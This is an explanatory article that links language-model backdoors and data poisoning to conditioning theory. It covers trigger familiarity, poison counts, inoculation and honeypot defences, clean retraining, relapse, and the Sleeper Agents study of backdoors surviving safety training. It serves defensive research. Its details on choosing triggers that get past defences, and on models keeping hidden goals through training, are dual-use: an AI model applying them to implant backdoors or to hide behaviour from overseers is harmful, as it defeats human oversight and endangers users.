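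No one has measured how the number of poisoned examples needed to implant a backdoor changes with the strength of an inoculation instruction. But Wichers and colleagues saw signs in two settings that inoculation protects less well when training lasts longer. They suspect that training overrides the model's original understanding of the instruction, which would also weaken the instruction's ability to block learning about the trigger.

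A honeypot behaves differently because it also learns from the poison. When Tang and colleagues raised the poison share from 2.5% to 12.5%, attack success with a word trigger stayed between 6% and 8%. Changing the honeypot's threshold had a much larger effect. At half the usual threshold, the main classifier learned from some of the poisoned examples, and attack success rose from 7% to 35%. At eight times the usual threshold, the classifier ignored so many clean examples that its accuracy fell to 67%.

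### Useful learning that gets blocked too

An instruction can also remove error from which the model would have learned something useful. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on responses that were both empathetic and playful, with an instruction to be playful. The instruction prevented the model from learning not only playfulness but also empathy, because playful responses already tend to be empathetic. Training with a fixed instruction can also tie a useful skill to that instruction, so that the model shows less of the skill later.

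Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, reduced both problems with a set of clean examples that made up 5% of the data. They paired these examples with varied ordinary prompts and repeated them to fill a quarter of the training run. All the other examples kept the inoculation instruction. In all six setups, the unwanted behaviour appeared less often under ordinary prompts than with standard inoculation, and on average the models retained more of the useful behaviour. The design resembles discrimination training, with the instruction in place of the tone.

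They also replaced up to half of the unwanted responses under the inoculation instruction with clean ones. Afterwards, the instruction produced less of the unwanted behaviour, roughly in proportion to the share replaced, as contingency would predict, but it still worked as a trigger.

Blocking also can't teach a model a correct answer that is missing from the training data. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim, even though inoculation prompting is meant to stop models from learning to agree with such claims.

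These defences are still limited mainly by what the defender knows. Mallen, one of Wichers's co-authors, notes that fine-tuning worked best with quite specific instructions, which require the developer to know how the model will misbehave. The method of Dymkiewicz and colleagues also requires examples known to be clean. When they deliberately let unwanted responses into the clean set, the unwanted behaviour appeared much more often under ordinary prompts. An attacker who hides poisoned examples among normal ones causes this kind of contamination.

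## Latent inhibition and familiar triggers

The defences above reduce learning about a trigger by adding something that already predicts the payload. An animal can also learn slowly about a cue because it has previously met the cue without consequence. This effect, called latent inhibition, raises the question of whether a familiar word makes a worse trigger than a rare one.

In 1959, the psychologists Robert Lubow and Ulric Moore showed sheep and goats a flashing light or a turning rotor ten times without any consequence. They then paired both the familiar cue and a new one with a shock to the leg. The animals needed more pairings before they lifted the leg in response to the familiar cue than to the new one.

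Other researchers have since found latent inhibition in many species, including honey bees, but Byrom, Msetfi and Murphy (2018), in *Human latent inhibition*, consider the evidence in humans weak. According to *A Rescorla-Wagner drift-diffusion model of conditioning and timing*, an animal usually learns about a familiar cue more slowly at first than about a new one, but reaches the same final level of responding.

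### Why the Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts no effect

The rule can't explain latent inhibition, because a neutral cue followed by nothing produces no error. The change in the cue's associative strength is αβ(0 − 0) = 0 on every exposure.

The rule would predict slower learning if the light had acquired a negative strength. This happens when an animal expects a shock, sees the light and gets no shock. The light then becomes a conditioned inhibitor, a cue that predicts the outcome's absence. But Lubow and Moore's animals had no reason to expect a shock during the exposures.

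A familiar cue also behaves differently from a conditioned inhibitor. In a summation test, an experimenter presents the cue together with a second cue that already predicts the outcome. A conditioned inhibitor reduces the response to the second cue, but a cue that the animal has only encountered before normally does not, as Liberal, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inhibitory properties of a latent inhibitor after its compound preexposure*. Conditioned inhibitors are fairly specific to one outcome, while exposure to a cue slows later learning about that cue whatever the outcome.

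### Attention, context and retrieval

Pearce and Hall's theory explains latent inhibition by a fall in the cue's associability, α. In its later version, the associability on the next trial is

new α = γ|λ − ΣV| + (1 − γ) × old α

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest surprise counts. When the outcome occurs, the cue gains Sαλ, where S is its fixed salience. During uneventful exposures the surprise is zero, so α shrinks by a fraction γ each time.

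Suppose that α starts at 0.5, γ is 0.2, S is 0.3 and λ is 1. Ten exposures reduce α to about 0.05. These are the associative strengths after each pairing with the outcome:

| Pairings | New cue | Cue with ten earlier exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.52 |

The first pairing teaches the animal almost nothing about the familiar cue, but the surprising outcome restores some of the cue's associability. Learning about the familiar cue soon lags learning about a novel one by only about two pairings, which matches the finding that prior exposure slows the start of learning without lowering its final level.

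The equation doesn't explain why a new cue starts with high associability. Geoffrey Hall and Gabriel Rodríguez proposed in 2010 that any new stimulus makes an animal expect something to happen. When nothing does, the animal loses interest in the cue and learns to associate it with the absence of consequences. Their theory predicts stronger latent inhibition if a new stimulus accompanies the cue on every exposure, because each new stimulus renews the expectation. Liberal and colleagues, including Hall and Rodríguez, tested this in people playing a video game in which coloured lights predicted attacks. Exposure to the light with new companions slowed later learning more than exposure to the light alone, and the light now also passed the summation test.

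Allan Wagner explained latent inhibition as the result of an association between the light and its context. During exposure, the animal learns that the light occurs in that chamber. The chamber then reminds the animal of the light before it appears, so the light is less surprising and the animal processes it less. This explains why moving the animal to a different chamber for training greatly weakens latent inhibition.

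Other psychologists argue that the animal learns the new association normally but has trouble retrieving it. At the test, the memory that the light meant nothing competes with the memory that it meant shock. In some experiments the effect fades when the test is delayed, which would be hard to explain if the animal had never learned the association.

Bonardi, Brilot and Jennings (2016), in *Learning About the CS During Latent Inhibition*, found evidence against the idea that animals simply ignore a familiar cue. They paired a familiar sound and a new cue with food. Rats responded less during the familiar sound, but their responding rose more steeply as food delivery approached. This suggests that they timed the food better, and that earlier exposure had taught them something useful about the sound.

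### A trigger in clean text is never followed by nothing

Lubow and Moore first exposed their animals to a stimulus that nothing followed. A language model can't have that experience, because when the trigger word "lighthouse" occurs in a clean document, more text follows and the model is trained to predict it. Each clean occurrence teaches the model to expect an ordinary continuation after the trigger, and that expectation competes with the payload.

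We can calculate the effect with the delta rule. Suppose the trigger occurs c times in clean data for every poisoned occurrence, and that the model can use only the trigger to predict the payload. The target is 1 on a poisoned occurrence, so the error is 1 − V. On a clean occurrence the target is 0 and the error is −V. Learning settles when the errors cancel:

(1 − V) − cV = 0, so V = 1/(1 + c)

With c = 9, V settles near 0.1. A model that predicts probabilities reaches the same value, because the payload follows one in ten occurrences of the trigger. If the trigger never occurs in clean data, c is zero and V can reach 1, as in the earlier derivation of the constant count.

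Suppose 1,800 of the sailing club's million clean documents mention a lighthouse, as do the prankster's 200 poisoned ones. V then settles at 0.1. If the club collects ten times as many documents of the same kind, 18,000 of them mention a lighthouse and V settles at about 0.01. The prankster would need 2,000 poisoned documents to return it to 0.1. But if the extra documents were about tax law and never mentioned a lighthouse, V would stay at 0.1.

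For a familiar trigger, the share of poisoned examples therefore matters among the examples that contain the trigger, rather than in the whole corpus. This share can be 100% for a rare trigger in an enormous corpus and tiny for a common word in a small one.

The prediction differs from latent inhibition in animals because the clean occurrences lower the final level of learning rather than only delaying it. Partial reward, in which the outcome follows only some presentations of the cue, is a closer match in conditioning. Burke and colleagues' mice still learned well when only a tenth of the tones brought a reward, which corresponds to a c of 9.

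A network can also avoid the limit by using context. Suppose the clean documents mention lighthouses only in stories, while the prankster mentions them only in weather requests. A network with many layers can learn a feature that responds only when a lighthouse appears in a weather request. This combination never occurs in the clean data, so its c is zero. The limit of 1/(1 + c) applies only if the network can't distinguish the poisoned occurrences from the clean ones, or doesn't learn to.

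### A trigger that never took hold

The clearest case of a familiar trigger failing comes from models that predict DNA sequences instead of words. *Poisoning the Genome* (Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) trained two such models from scratch, with 100 million and 800 million parameters. Two of its three triggers imitated natural sequences, the TATA box and the CTCF binding site, and the third was a sequence absent from the training genomes. The payload was a long, repetitive stretch of DNA.

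All three triggers worked in the smaller model. In the larger one, the TATA-box trigger never worked, even when poisoned sequences made up 2% of the training data. The larger model reads DNA in blocks of six letters, and this trigger consisted of two blocks. The researchers had removed that pair of blocks from the clean data, but the second block alone was the third most common of the 4,096 possible blocks. It occurred about 31 million times, compared with about 27,000 poisoned occurrences.

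Koilakos and colleagues argue that the model relied mainly on the last block, whose ordinary continuations overwhelmed the payload. As a rough check, the delta rule predicts that if the model used only the last block, the payload's probability should be about its probability in a clean model plus the local share of poisoned occurrences.

| Trigger | Poisoned occurrences per clean occurrence of the last block | Payload probability predicted from the last block | Payload probability measured |
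|---|---|---|---|
| TATA box | 0.0009 | 0.23% | 0.21% |
| CTCF site | 0.0045 | 0.49% | 99.9% |
| Absent sequence | 0.0039 | 0.42% | 99.8% |

The probabilities are for the first block of the payload. The simple rule predicts the failure almost exactly but is wrong by a factor of more than 200 for the two triggers that worked. With those triggers, the network must have used the earlier blocks as well. The evidence for this is even stronger in the smaller model, which reads one letter at a time. All three backdoors formed there, even though every part of every trigger was one of four extremely common letters.

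It is less clear why the larger model didn't learn to use both blocks of the TATA-box trigger. Koilakos and colleagues found that replacing the last block changed the clean model's prediction 2.8 times as much as replacing the first, and they conclude that the first block had too little influence to support an exception. But they tested a model that hadn't been trained on the poison, so the result can't show what that training could have taught it. The triggers that worked also had three and four blocks, which gave the model more context to use. One failure isn't enough to separate the effect of a familiar ending from the effect of a short trigger.

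### Common and rare words at equal count

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, varied a trigger's familiarity while holding the number of poisoned examples fixed. They fine-tuned three models that describe what code does, with a false description as the payload. The trigger was a line of code that never runs. They tried 96 different words in one position in that line, each found in 0.1% to 1% of the training examples, and trained a separate set of models for each word.

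Attack success was lower for more common words, but the relation was weak. The correlation was −0.22 in one model, −0.40 in another and −0.11 in the third, where it was not statistically significant. Six symbols absent from the training data did better than the average word in 17 of 18 runs. But these were Greek letters and emojis, which also look more unusual than the lowercase words, so their advantage could come from salience as well as novelty.

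Each dataset had 10,000 examples, ten of them poisoned, so c was between about 1 and 10 for the word that changed. If the models had relied on this word alone, attack success could not have exceeded about 50% for the rarest words and 9% for the most common. One model's attack success stayed above 88% for every word, probably because it used the rest of the line, which was the same in every poisoned example.

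Wang and colleagues expected rare words to cause fewer false alarms, in which the payload appears without the trigger. As expected, the symbols caused almost none. But among the 96 ordinary words, the rarer ones caused slightly more, and this relation was statistically significant in one model. Discrimination training could explain it, because a common word appears in many clean examples that train the model not to produce the payload.

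The same experiments include an exception to the constant count. With 20 poisoned examples and an unchanging trigger, attack success stayed above 60% in two models as the dataset grew from 100,000 to 300,000 examples, but fell to between 2% and 3% on the full dataset of 454,451. The trigger was made of ordinary code, and even its rarest word occurred in about 1% of examples, so the clean data contained thousands of competing occurrences. But their number rose by only half between 300,000 examples and the full dataset, and the simple rule predicts low success at both sizes. The local share could have contributed to the drop, but it can't explain why the drop was so sudden.

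Familiar triggers don't always do worse than rare ones, either. In Hu and colleagues' largest agent, an ordinary-text trigger succeeded 92.7% of the time and a rare string only 10.5%, although the agent also encountered the two in different ways.

### Slower learning about everything

A network that has trained for a long time may also become worse at learning anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. This would make backdoors harder to implant late in training, regardless of the trigger. Latent inhibition affects only the familiar cue, which is why Lubow and Moore compared a familiar cue with a new one in the same animals.

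Souly and colleagues used a trigger that was essentially new to the models, so their experiments test for loss of plasticity and not for latent inhibition. They found no loss of plasticity in Pythia, since early and late checkpoints learned the backdoor equally readily.

Souly and colleagues got a different result when they fine-tuned Llama. Twenty poisoned examples were enough to implant the backdoor at the beginning of fine-tuning, but not at the end. The clean examples that came before the late poisoned ones did not contain the trigger, so latent inhibition can't explain the difference. The researchers suspect that the clean training changed the weights in a way that made the payload harder to learn. If so, the order of the data matters even when the trigger is new to the model.

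### Giving a network a Pearce–Hall memory

Plain gradient descent has no equivalent of associability, because it keeps no record of how surprising each cue has been. Adam keeps a record for each weight, but a run of large errors makes its steps smaller relative to the gradient, whereas in Pearce and Hall's theory a run of surprises makes learning faster.

Qiao built the missing record into an attention layer, which keeps a running average of past errors for each feature of a key. The layer writes more strongly to memory when a key's features have a history of large errors. In a controlled simulation, the layer updated its memory 1.75 times as fast for a cue whose outcome had varied as for an equally familiar cue whose outcome had been constant. The ordinary delta rule updated both at the same rate.

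This ability did not improve performance. Qiao trained small models on a task that mixed reliable and unreliable cues, which should favour a separate learning rate for each. The new layer was right 75.5% of the time and the ordinary delta rule 75.9%. Over ten runs, the results rule out an advantage of more than about a quarter of a percentage point. The models could adjust how strongly past errors affected their writing, but training left this setting close to zero, so they hardly used the mechanism.

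The experiment concerns memory within a prompt, so it doesn't show how such a rule would affect backdoors in the weights. But it is a reason not to assume that a network will develop cue-specific learning rates just because they seem useful.

### Pre-exposure as a defence

As a defence, a developer could try to make likely triggers familiar by adding clean documents that contain them. In the club's case, this would mean adding ordinary weather reports that mention lighthouses. Unlike inoculation prompting, this defence wouldn't require the developer to know the payload, because any normal continuation competes with it.

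The number of clean documents a developer would need to add depends on the number of candidate triggers. Under the simple rule, holding V to 0.1 against 250 poisoned documents takes 2,250 clean documents that contain the trigger. Protecting against 10,000 candidates would take 22.5 million documents, or about a seventh of the largest corpus that Souly and colleagues used. The developer could use fewer documents by including several candidates in each. The developer would not need to add any for common words, because the clean data already contain them.

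The timing of the clean documents matters a great deal. If they all come before the poison, the linear rule predicts no protection, for the same reason that it predicts no latent inhibition. The earlier log-odds example predicts a little protection. The payload starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so each clean document produces an error of only −0.001. Even 10,000 of them would only halve the payload's probability, and about seven extra poisoned examples would offset that.

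Clean documents mixed in with the poison work much better in these equations, because the model has begun to predict the payload and each clean document produces a larger error. A developer who doesn't know where the poison is should therefore spread the clean documents throughout training. Early exposure could help an attacker, since a model that has learned to recognise a rare word might connect it with a payload more easily. In some animal experiments, exposure to a cue speeds up later learning about it.

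The defence is weakest against triggers that the developer doesn't think of. An attacker can combine two familiar words, and a 50,000-word vocabulary has 2.5 billion ordered pairs. Clean documents that contain each word separately would protect the model only if it failed to learn the combination, as the larger DNA model did with the TATA box. The smaller DNA model learned such combinations easily.

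Even for a known trigger, the model might learn to behave normally only in the kind of document the developer added. Varying those documents widely would make this less likely. A direct test would keep the trigger, payload and poison count fixed and vary the number of clean documents that contain the whole trigger. Placing those documents before the poison in some runs and mixing them with it in others would show whether order matters as much as the equations predict.

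## Extinction, relapse and clean retraining

The obvious way to remove a backdoor from a model is to train it further on clean data. The closest parallel in conditioning seems to be extinction, the decline of a learned response when the cue appears without the outcome. For example, a dog that salivates at a tone gradually stops if the tone keeps sounding without food.

Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, extinction reverses learning. Without food, λ is zero, so the prediction error is negative and the tone loses strength. With αβ at 0.3, the tone's strength falls from 1 to 0.7 after one trial without food and to 0.03 after ten. The dog should then treat it almost like a tone it has never heard. *The computational nature of memory modification* calls this prediction the rule's main weakness, because an extinguished response can return.

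### Four ways a response returns

**Spontaneous recovery** is the return of a response after time has passed. Samuel Gershman and colleagues gave rats three pairings of a tone and a shock, and the next day played the tone 24 times without a shock. The rats' fear fell, but it had returned 30 days later.

**Reinstatement** is the return of an extinguished response after the animal meets the outcome again without the cue. In a second experiment, Gershman and colleagues gave rats two shocks without the tone on the day after extinction. A day later, the rats feared the tone again. According to *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, such shocks have more effect if the animal gets them where it will be tested.

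**Renewal** is the return of an extinguished response in a context other than the one used for extinction. *SSCC TD*, a paper on simulating conditioning, describes an experiment in which Mark Bouton and Charles Peck paired a tone with food 40 times in one chamber. Some animals then had 28 extinction trials in the same chamber, and others had them in a second one. When the second group went back to the first chamber, the response reappeared. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* notes that researchers have found renewal in humans, rodents and pigeons, with both pleasant and unpleasant outcomes.

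**Rapid reacquisition** is the faster relearning of a response that was learned and then extinguished. In 1992, James Kehoe and colleagues reported that rabbits trained to close an inner eyelid at a signal relearned the response after extinction much faster than they had first learned it.

### A second memory

Bouton concluded that extinction leaves the original memory in place and adds a new one that competes with it. The tone now has two meanings, and the context helps determine which one the animal retrieves. The extinction memory is more tied to its context than the original memory is. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* points out that fear also tends to return in a third place, where the animal has experienced neither the shocks nor the extinction.

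The Rescorla–Wagner rule can produce some renewal if we count the chamber as a cue. Suppose a tone with a strength of 1 goes through extinction in a new chamber that is equally salient. Both lose strength at the same rate until their sum is zero, which leaves the tone at 0.5 and the chamber at −0.5. Back in the old chamber, half of the tone's strength reappears. But *SSCC TD* cites plenty of evidence that adding strengths this way can't explain every case of renewal.

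Neither account explains when an animal will form a new memory instead of changing the old one. Song, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, propose an answer based on latent causes, hidden states of the world that the animal infers from events. When shocks suddenly stop, a rat infers that a new, safe cause has taken over and learns about that cause, while what it knew about the dangerous cause stays the same. A month later, or after a new shock, the rat again infers that the dangerous cause is likely to be active.

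In a calculation with their parameter values, a single trial can strongly change which cause the rat infers. A new cause starts with an expected shock probability of 5%, and each shock closes 40% of the gap to 100%. After three pairings of tone and shock, the expected probability for that cause is 79%. Suppose that, when the tone next sounds, this old cause and a new one seem equally likely to the rat. If no shock follows, the probability of a new cause rises to 82%, but if a shock follows, the probability of the old cause rises to 94%. In the second case, the rat continues to learn about the old cause.

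This suggests that extinction should work better if the shocks gradually become rarer. Gershman and colleagues tested this by giving rats shocks with the 1st, 3rd, 6th, 10th and 15th of 24 tones. Another group also got five shocks, but these became more frequent. Although the two sequences differed on only two trials, fear returned much less in the rats whose shocks became rarer, both after 30 days and after reinstatement.

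The original latent-cause model failed to predict the difference between those two groups. Song and colleagues had to add assumptions, including that a rat settles on the single most likely explanation between sessions. Their model then reproduced the order of the groups but not the amount of fear in each. The evidence for latent causes is therefore weaker than the evidence for gradual extinction itself, which other researchers have replicated in people.

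### Clean training is closer to waiting

Extinction requires presenting the cue without the outcome. For the sailing club's model, that would mean training on lighthouse requests paired with plain answers. If the club instead keeps training on weather reports that never mention a lighthouse, the trigger never appears and extinction can't occur. Similarly, under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a tone's strength doesn't change while the dog waits in silence. Any loss of the backdoor must therefore come from interference, the small shrinkage ε in the earlier derivation.

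Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, came closest to testing this distinction. They put eight backdoors into models from three families, with payloads such as a change of language, a change of sentiment or a fixed sentence. They then trained the models for 20 updates on web text in which 1% of the passages contained one of the triggers, followed by the passage's normal continuation. With 1,024 passages per batch, that was about 200 triggered passages, which was enough to suppress the targeted backdoor. In a control model trained for 20 updates on web text without triggers, the backdoors worked as well as before.

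Twenty updates may be too few for interference to show. Souly and colleagues saw the slow decline in Pythia over runs of at least 1,700 clean updates. They had implanted the backdoor using three mixtures of poisoned and clean data. All three brought attack success close to 100%, but the backdoor then faded at different rates.

Differences in initial associative strength, which an attack success rate near 100% can hide, can't alone explain why some backdoors faded more slowly than others. One model's attack success fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 updates, so their curves crossed. This couldn't happen if each backdoor had a single strength that decayed according to the same fixed rule. Because they had only three mixtures, the researchers drew no conclusion about which kind of poisoning lasts longest.

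Interference can eventually remove a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 later clean examples brought attack success close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) also found that ordinary fine-tuning removed backdoors without retraining the trigger. But its payloads were long sequences that a model had to reproduce exactly, so slight damage would count as removal.

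How fast a backdoor fades probably depends on how much the clean data conflict with the payload. Souly and colleagues tested an extreme case. Their backdoor made models switch to German, and they trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English, which opposed the payload without ever showing the trigger. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly reduced attack success, and 100 or more brought it below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero. Yiming Zhang and colleagues' earlier results fit this pattern. Their backdoors for producing gibberish survived later fine-tuning, but most of their backdoors for obeying harmful requests, which safety training directly opposes, did not.

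Training against the payload is not extinction either. The model may have learned to avoid German while still recognising the trigger. The backdoor could then return if something leads the model to use German again. The attack success rate can't distinguish this from removal of the backdoor.

### Sleeper Agents and a replication

The best-known study of backdoor persistence is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained language models to repeat a hostile sentence or write insecure code when a trigger appeared, then applied the standard safety training of the time. The backdoors often survived, especially in larger models and in models that had learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad. Many readers took this as a sign that a model could keep a bad goal through training.

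Conditioning theory makes the backdoor's survival less surprising. Most of the safety training didn't contain the trigger, so it was closer to letting time pass than to extinction. Hubinger and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that drew out the bad behaviour and penalised it. This made some models better at recognising the exact trigger, just as discrimination training makes an animal better at telling similar sounds apart.

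Later work found that persistence depends heavily on details. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, an Alignment Forum report, repeated the hostile-sentence experiment with Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Before further training, all the models produced the payload on every triggered prompt. The experimenters then fine-tuned each model on ordinary questions without the trigger, paired with either normal, helpful answers or answers in the voice of a pirate.

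| Model | Trained on answers written after hidden reasoning? | Optimiser used to implant the backdoor | Effect of normal answers | Effect of pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

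The most persistent backdoor was in a small model that had not trained on answers written after hidden reasoning, although *Sleeper Agents* would suggest the opposite. This backdoor was also trained with the fewest poisoned examples, about 50,000 compared with more than 200,000 for each of the others. Among the 70B models, however, more poisoned training generally made a backdoor harder to remove.

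"Removed" is too strong a word for the last column, because the backdoor sometimes came back. It returned when the experimenters took a model trained to talk like a pirate and trained it to talk normally again. This looks like renewal, with the pirate voice as the extinction context, although the trigger was absent from the pirate training. In several other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in training on normal answers and returned as the same training continued. That resembles spontaneous recovery, but the experimenters don't know what caused it and couldn't predict when it would happen.

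Removal also required unusually high learning rates and left the models noticeably worse on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Cutting the learning rate to a third made pirate training take more than ten times as many updates, so interference was far from proportional to the learning rate.

Backdoors in LLM agents also fade only partially. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found that clean fine-tuning cut attack success from 100% to between 7% and 20% in three models, and that reinforcement learning left most of the remaining attack success in place. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors from pretraining can also survive clean post-training.

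### Relearning from a few examples

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested for rapid reacquisition in image classifiers. They cleaned backdoored models with several leading methods and confirmed that attack success was low. They then retrained the models for five passes on 1,000 images, which included less than 1% of the original number of poisoned images. When the attacker had poisoned 5% of a set of 50,000 images, the retraining set contained fewer than 25 poisoned images.

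The backdoors came back quickly after every practical removal method. Models cleaned by two of the best methods, pruning suspicious units and fine-tuning on clean images, returned to average attack success rates of about 82% and 85%. A model that never had the backdoor did not learn it from the images that restored it in the cleaned models, so the cleaned models must have kept something that helped them relearn it.

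Min and colleagues removed backdoors almost completely by training models on images that contained the real trigger but had the correct labels. In a typical setting, attack success was 1.3% after this training and 2.2% after the attempt to restore the backdoor. The method is impractical because a defender rarely knows the real trigger. A method that reconstructs the trigger from the model was less resistant to relearning.

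This is almost the reverse of what happens in animals. Rabbits relearn quickly even though their extinction trials included the cue. In the image classifiers, retraining with the trigger came close to the unlearning that the Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts, and relearning was fast mainly when the trigger had been missing from retraining. The comparison isn't exact, since the classifier learned a different label for the triggered image, whereas an animal in extinction gets the cue with no outcome after it.

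A network with two weights in sequence shows how this could happen. The first weight, v, connects the trigger to an internal unit, and the second, u, connects that unit to the payload. The response to the trigger is uv, and both weights are 1 after poisoning. Training on the trigger with a normal answer shrinks both weights together, so each is about 0.14 when the response has fallen to 0.02. Clean training without the trigger gives v no gradient, but it can reduce u if the unit also responds to ordinary text. The response then reaches 0.02 when u is 0.02 and v is still 1.

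The two networks now behave identically, but they relearn at different speeds. A small step of gradient descent on a poisoned example changes the response in proportion to u² + v², which is 0.04 in the first network and 1.00 in the second. The second network initially relearns 25 times as fast because it still detects the trigger. These numbers are illustrative and were not measured on Min and colleagues' models.

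Their own explanation is that the ordinary methods stop as soon as the backdoor no longer works, which leaves the weights close to those of a model where it does. To test this, they mixed the weights of each cleaned model with those of the original backdoored one. For models cleaned by most methods, attack success passed 20% once the backdoored model supplied more than half of the mixture. For models trained on the real trigger, it was at most 2% at that point and stayed low until the backdoored model supplied more than 80%.

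### A memory that does not recover

Qiao proved that spontaneous recovery is impossible in one kind of learner, the running memory of keys and values in linear attention. Under the delta rule, each presentation of a cue's key with an empty value reduces the response to that cue by a fixed fraction. Plain linear attention can't extinguish anything, because adding an empty value leaves the memory unchanged.

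If all keys written after a cue's extinction are orthogonal to the cue's key, the new writes don't change the response to that cue, because a write changes the response only in proportion to the overlap between the keys. The response therefore stays the same, or shrinks if the memory decays. There is no second memory that could fade and allow the original response to return.

The proof covers a single memory and doesn't apply if later keys overlap with the old cue or if the model has several layers, so Qiao also tested 60 small trained models with one or two layers. The largest recovery in any setting, averaged over runs, was 0.29% of the original response. One setting had seemed to show an 8% recovery, but most of it disappeared when Qiao added proper controls by comparing the old cue with a cue that never appeared in training and keeping the tests within the range of positions used in training.

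Relearning was no faster either. In a simulation of the delta rule, one new pairing after extinction restored 1.06 times the response that the same pairing gave to a fresh cue. These results concern memory within a prompt. The relapses in Min and colleagues' classifiers and in the Llama models involved weights spread over many layers, a case that Qiao's proof does not cover.

### Removing a backdoor and checking that it stays removed

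If the developer knows the trigger, the best-supported way to suppress the backdoor is to train the model on the trigger paired with normal responses. This takes relatively little data. Bouger and colleagues used about 500 poisoned passages to implant each backdoor and about 200 to suppress it. If the trigger is unknown, the developer can guess it, or can use a reconstructed one and accept weaker protection.

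Removing one backdoor sometimes suppresses others. Training Llama 8B to ignore the trigger for German also suppressed the backdoor for French, as did removing the backdoors that changed upper and lower case. Removing a different type of backdoor had little effect on those with a fixed sentence as the payload. Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant and then remove their own backdoors to try to suppress an attacker's. Developers couldn't rely on this, given the fixed-sentence exceptions. The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts no such transfer between triggers that share no features.

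Min and colleagues offer another way to improve on a reconstructed trigger. At each update, their method moves a copy of the model's weights partway back towards the backdoored model, where the backdoor is stronger, and updates the model using the gradient computed there. Across their main image tests, average attack success after attempted relearning was between 1% and 7.5%. Accuracy on clean images fell by about two or three percentage points. Nobody has shown that this works for a language model.

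Varying the context should also help. In the earlier calculation, extinction in one new chamber left the tone with half its strength because the chamber absorbed the other half of the change. With m equally salient new contexts, the tone keeps 1/(m + 1) of its original strength, which is 0.2 for four contexts and 0.1 for nine. For the sailing club, this means giving plain-prose answers to lighthouse requests across letters, stories and questions as well as weather reports.

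Variety among the triggered documents matters more for a language model than the linear rule implies. The rule suggests that ordinary documents would have the same effect, since a context with negative strength recovers when it appears without the trigger. But a language model can't give the payload a probability below zero, and in an ordinary document the payload is already very unlikely, so there is almost no error to restore the context's strength. None of these studies removed a backdoor in one kind of document and then tested it in another, which would test for renewal directly.

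A measured attack success rate of zero is a poor reason to stop retraining. If none of 100 triggered prompts produces the payload, the true rate could still be about 3%. In the earlier log-odds example, the trigger raised the payload's probability from 0.1% to 94%. A trigger that still produces the payload 3% of the time has kept about a third of that gain in log-odds. Raising the rate to 50% would take about 44 new poisoned examples, compared with 79 for a model never trained on the trigger.

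A better check is to try to bring the backdoor back. Each form of relapse in animals suggests a test:

| Relapse in animals | Test for a cleaned model | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid reacquisition | Retrain on a few poisoned examples | Image classifiers regained 82% and 85% after two leading defences |
| Spontaneous recovery | Continue the clean training | Backdoor returned in several Llama runs |
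| Renewal | Change the style or type of document | Backdoor returned when a pirate model learned to talk normally |
| Reinstatement | Train on the payload without the trigger | Not tested in these studies |

Each test needs a control model that never had the backdoor, as in Min and colleagues' experiments, because a few poisoned examples might be enough to implant a new one. The tests also require a known trigger, so a developer can use them to compare removal methods on deliberately planted backdoors, but not to certify that a model has no undiscovered backdoors.

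## Backdoors learned from descriptions

In the poisoning experiments described so far, the payload usually followed the trigger in the training data, much as food follows a tone. But a document can also describe a backdoor without containing an example of it. Suppose the sailing club's prankster writes 200 newsletter articles in prose, each mentioning that the club's model rhymes whenever a request refers to a lighthouse. None of the articles contains a rhyming report. If the trained model then rhymes about lighthouses, it has learned the response without any conditioning trials, so a theory based on pairings has no data from which to predict the result.

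### Descriptions and demonstrations

Hu and colleagues compared the two kinds of poison in models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. They pretrained each model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Some runs used demonstrations, which were conversations where a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the payload, an unrequested command. Other runs used descriptions, which were ordinary prose that presented the link between trigger and payload as a fact. They then gave every model the same clean post-training to turn it into an agent.

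The researchers gave each agent about 1,000 prompts containing the trigger and let it try each prompt 32 times. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of the 32 tries produced the payload. These are the averages over three seeds after all post-training:

| Trigger | Parameters | Descriptions | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 600 million | 13.1% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 0.3% |
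| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% | 3.2% |
| Rare string | 600 million | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 0.0% |

Descriptions did better on average in every row, and their success rose with model size. Individual runs varied widely, from 24% to 84% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary-text trigger. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the payload.

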